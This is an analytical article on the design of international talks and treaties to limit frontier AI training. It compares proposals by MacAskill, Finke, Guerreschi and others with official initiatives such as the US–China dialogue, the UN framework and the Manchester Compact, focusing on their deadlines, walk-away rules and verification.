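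The plan depends on preparation. MacAskill expects the prospect of a convention to make governments and think tanks draft proposals in advance, just as most of the work on a new constitution happens before the constitutional convention meets. Without it, a one-month deadline could produce a worse result than tossing a coin on the first day, as happened in the example based on Damiano and colleagues.

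Preparing for the talks would be difficult because nobody knows when the panel will declare that the threshold has been reached. Governments work hardest just before a date, but here they would know how long the talks would last without knowing when they would start. A reader's comment below the note adds that the explosion might never come, or that the panel might declare it too early. The same reader suggests that countries that don't believe in the explosion might make larger concessions in advance, thinking they would never have to honour them. That could make early drafting easier, though these countries would have good reason to back out once the panel announced its decision.

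### What happens on the thirty-first day

MacAskill's note doesn't cover what happens if the month ends without a treaty. It says the convention could continue if more time were clearly needed, but not who would decide that. If delegates expect more time, they have little reason to make their hardest concessions in the first month. If the talks aren't extended, the American promise to pause runs out and training presumably resumes. That suits whoever is ahead, and a leader won't concede much to avoid a race if it expects to do well from one.

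The plan also leaves open what the United States would do if another state resumed training on the tenth day. That state would lose its place at the convention, which would mean little if the talks were going badly. Under the 1992 US law on nuclear testing, the ban would be lifted if a foreign state tested after a given date. A promise to pause AI development could include a similar clause.

Verification would have to work from the first day, since countries must verifiably pause frontier AI development to attend. This is easy for most countries because they have no frontier developers, but inspectors could not find and check China's large data centres in the first week of a one-month convention. Governments would have to set up inspections beforehand, perhaps years before anyone knew whether the convention would take place.

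The plan's only walk-away rule applies to scientists. MacAskill suggests that machine learning researchers could form a union and agree that, once the panel has declared the threshold, they will keep working only if the United States follows the plan. This threat includes a demand, a rough deadline and a consequence, but it is hard to believe because each researcher would gain by staying at work while others left. It would also weaken just when the union needed it, because AI systems would by then be doing much of the research.

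Some governments already support part of the design. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore a new institution that could, among other things, bring governments together when AI systems cross defined thresholds of capability. The text doesn't define the thresholds, and neither the United States nor China was among the first 22 signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By November, 32 states had signed.

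The thresholds will themselves have to be negotiated. The leader will want to set a high threshold if reaching it means having to stop, and its developers would have good reason to argue that they haven't reached it yet.

### An assembly on the model of 1787

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group, is named after a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, with no veto over the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union opposed that plan, and no such system came about. Guerreschi argues in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025) that ordinary treaty-making is too slow for AI. He calls instead for a "time-bound" assembly of states modelled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. The United States, China and other powerful states would have more say than the rest.

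Guerreschi doesn't say how long the assembly would last, whether training would stop during it, or what would happen if it ran out of time. The historical model, the 1787 convention in Philadelphia, had no deadline. Its delegates sat from 25 May to 17 September.

The model does include a way around vetoes. Any amendment to the existing constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required the consent of all 13 states, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone had blocked a proposed import tax. The delegates in Philadelphia wrote that once nine states had ratified the new constitution, it would take effect among those nine. Rhode Island, which had sent nobody to the convention, ratified only in May 1790, more than a year after the new government had started work and days after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off the state's trade.

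The rule that the US Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it was a walk-away rule like the one that produced the landmine treaty. The willing states went ahead and left the others to decide whether to join. It worked on Rhode Island because the union could manage without it. Virginia and New York, which were much harder to replace, ratified soon after the ninth state, but the vote in both was close. In an agreement on frontier training, the United States and China would both be as hard to replace as Virginia. Giving them more votes recognises this but doesn't solve the problem, because each has a veto if its share is large enough to block a decision, and may refuse to take part if it isn't.

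Guerreschi also objects to letting the United States and China write the treaty on their own, partly because outsiders couldn't judge their progress until they published a text. The Philadelphia convention had the same fault, since its delegates met behind closed doors and published nothing until they had finished.

### Time limits on the treaty

Finke instead sets a five-year term for the limits on AI development, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

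If talks run out of time, limits on AI training never begin, and if a treaty expires, limits that were already working stop. In both cases, a state that wants to train freely can get what it wants by refusing to agree. If a treaty instead lasts until the parties agree to relax it, refusing to agree keeps the limits in force, which favors the states that want them.

In the fifth year of Finke's proposal, the parties would therefore be negotiating anew under a hard deadline, and the most reluctant party could end the limits by refusing both the conditions and the extension. He suggests naming in advance a subset of the signatories whose agreement would be enough. If that subset included both the United States and China, either could still block agreement.

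New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows the risk. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it shortly before it would have expired in 2021. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

A shorter term makes the original treaty easier to reach, since less depends on who gets the better deal. But it also brings the next negotiation closer. If each renewal takes six months to negotiate, a five-year treaty leaves four and a half years free of bargaining, while a one-year treaty leaves six months. Finke adds that developers who expect the limits to end will use the last part of the term to prepare, so the treaty might have to restrict that preparation too.

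Five years may be too long for a cap on the computing power used in training. Even with the most favourable change to Gan's example, cooperation could last only about 32 months while both sides kept adding chips. A five-year treaty would probably also need a limit on new chips or scheduled reductions.

The four-month notice period matches the shortest time yet taken to build a frontier data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the leading signatories and is starting to build. If the notice period were longer, a signatory might still be bound by the agreement when the outsider caught up. Four months is short for an international agreement. In a sample of 86 that Finke cites, about 72% of notice periods were longer.

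Notice periods help the other parties only if the departing state respects them, and a government that meant to race in secret wouldn't give notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed the decision before the notice period ended, and announced it again in 2003. Many other members still don't recognise that withdrawal.

Finke's paper starts from a signed agreement. It doesn't cover how long governments should spend negotiating one, or what the willing governments should do if the talks fail. His proposal and MacAskill's therefore complement each other, since a convention could adopt a treaty with a fixed term.

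### Plans without an end date

Other plans would keep limits in place until certain conditions are met. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, these conditions include, by Finke's account, an established consensus that methods of controlling superintelligent AI work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI with caution. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also proceeds in stages. Gan's calculations tested Plan A.

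Conditions fit the purpose better than dates because nobody can know today whether controlling superintelligent AI will take two years or 20. A five-year treaty might end just before researchers succeeded. However, somebody has to decide when a condition has been met. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose, while others might try to keep the limits in place after they had become unnecessary. If a condition requires a particular country to join the global project, that country can keep the limits in force by staying out.

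Conditions in a treaty let parties stall after it is agreed instead of during the negotiation. A panel that never reaches consensus causes the same delay as a delegation that keeps raising new objections. A review date would limit this. Finke's plan has something close to one, since his organisation has five years to produce conditions that the parties accept.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a unilateral pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026 that follows one from September. He said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. According to IBTimes UK, the essay also proposed principles for legislation, including outside audits and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

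A delay like this can begin at once, and nobody can veto it. But it doesn't bind anyone else, so rivals who keep training could gain six weeks or more on Anthropic. Eisenhower's 1958 offer, by contrast, tied a one-year halt in nuclear tests to negotiations and to Soviet restraint. A company could make its offer more useful to negotiators by promising a longer delay if named competitors matched it by a given date. Competition law might hinder such an arrangement, which is one reason to involve governments.

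### Talking without signing

In 2026 the American government was willing to talk about AI but not to accept binding limits. At a summit in Delhi in February, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States still signed the summit's declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. Seven months later it agreed to the dialogue with China.

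There is a reasonable case for informal talks. A warning line is useful from the day it opens and doesn't need inspectors or a Senate vote. Exchanging test methods could give the two countries the shared vocabulary they would need to write any limit on training. Informal talks also can't collapse the way a conference can, so neither leader has to fear a public failure. The UN has made a similar choice, since Guterres wants compatible national approaches and has not asked for a single set of rules.

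Strictly speaking, the American government isn't stalling either, because it doesn't pretend to want a treaty. But it still benefits from delay, because its developers keep training models and it can point to the dialogue when critics ask what it is doing about the risks. If the dialogue is doing useful preparatory work, it should produce visible results, such as officials using the incident line for a real incident or publishing a list of dangers that both countries accept. If the next two or three meetings between Trump and Xi produce neither, the dialogue will look more like a substitute for an agreement than a step towards one.

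### The official talks and the proposals compared

The table compares the official initiatives with the proposals that use a time limit. "Not stated" means the organisers or authors have not announced a rule.

| Initiative or proposal | Length | Freeze on training | Who may leave | What leaving means | Extension | Response to a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Open-ended | No | Either government | Loss of the warning line | Not needed | None, since both must agree |
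| UN framework | One year from November 2026 | No | Any state | Not stated | Not stated | Countries keep their own approaches |
| Manchester Compact | Until 27–28 November 2027 | No | Any G20 member | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Paris Call | Open-ended | No | Any signatory | Nothing yet, though Macron wants to link it to market access | Not needed | The willing sign without the rest |
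| Red lines call of 2025 | Until the end of 2026 | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| MacAskill's convention | One month from a declared threshold | Yes, for every state that attends | Not stated | A state that resumes training loses its seat | Possible, with no rule for granting it | Not stated, though the United States would probably decide |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan | Time-bound, but with no length given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | More weight for powerful states |
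| Finke's agreement | Five years for the limits, no rule for the talks | Only once the treaty is in force | Any signatory, after extraordinary events | Freedom to train after four months' notice | Two years, if the parties agree | The limits end, unless a named subset can decide |

The year that Guterres gave governments ends on 23 November 2027, four days before the Manchester summit opens. The two processes could support each other if Britain and the new Secretary-General worked from the same draft. They could also give every government an excuse to wait, since governments in each forum can leave the hard questions for the other. A second UN dialogue on AI, which the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* lists for May 2027 in New York, would be a good occasion to settle which forum handles which subject.

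Of all the official initiatives, the Manchester Compact would need the least work to become a test of a deadline with a walk-away rule. Britain and other willing members could announce early in 2027 that if the G20 had not agreed by 28 November, they would sign the text among themselves the next day. They could then borrow Macron's idea and, from a stated date, allow only developers that accept outside testing to sell frontier models in their markets. A member that blocked the Compact could no longer stop the others, and its companies would lose sales in those markets if they refused testing.

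Other governments might doubt that threat, because a country that shuts out the best models loses the use of them and the United States could respond with tariffs. The threat would be most credible if the signatories together made up a large market and the testing were cheap enough for most developers to accept. Even then, it would produce only an agreement on openness and outside checks, because the Compact, as Burnham has described it, contains no limit on frontier training.
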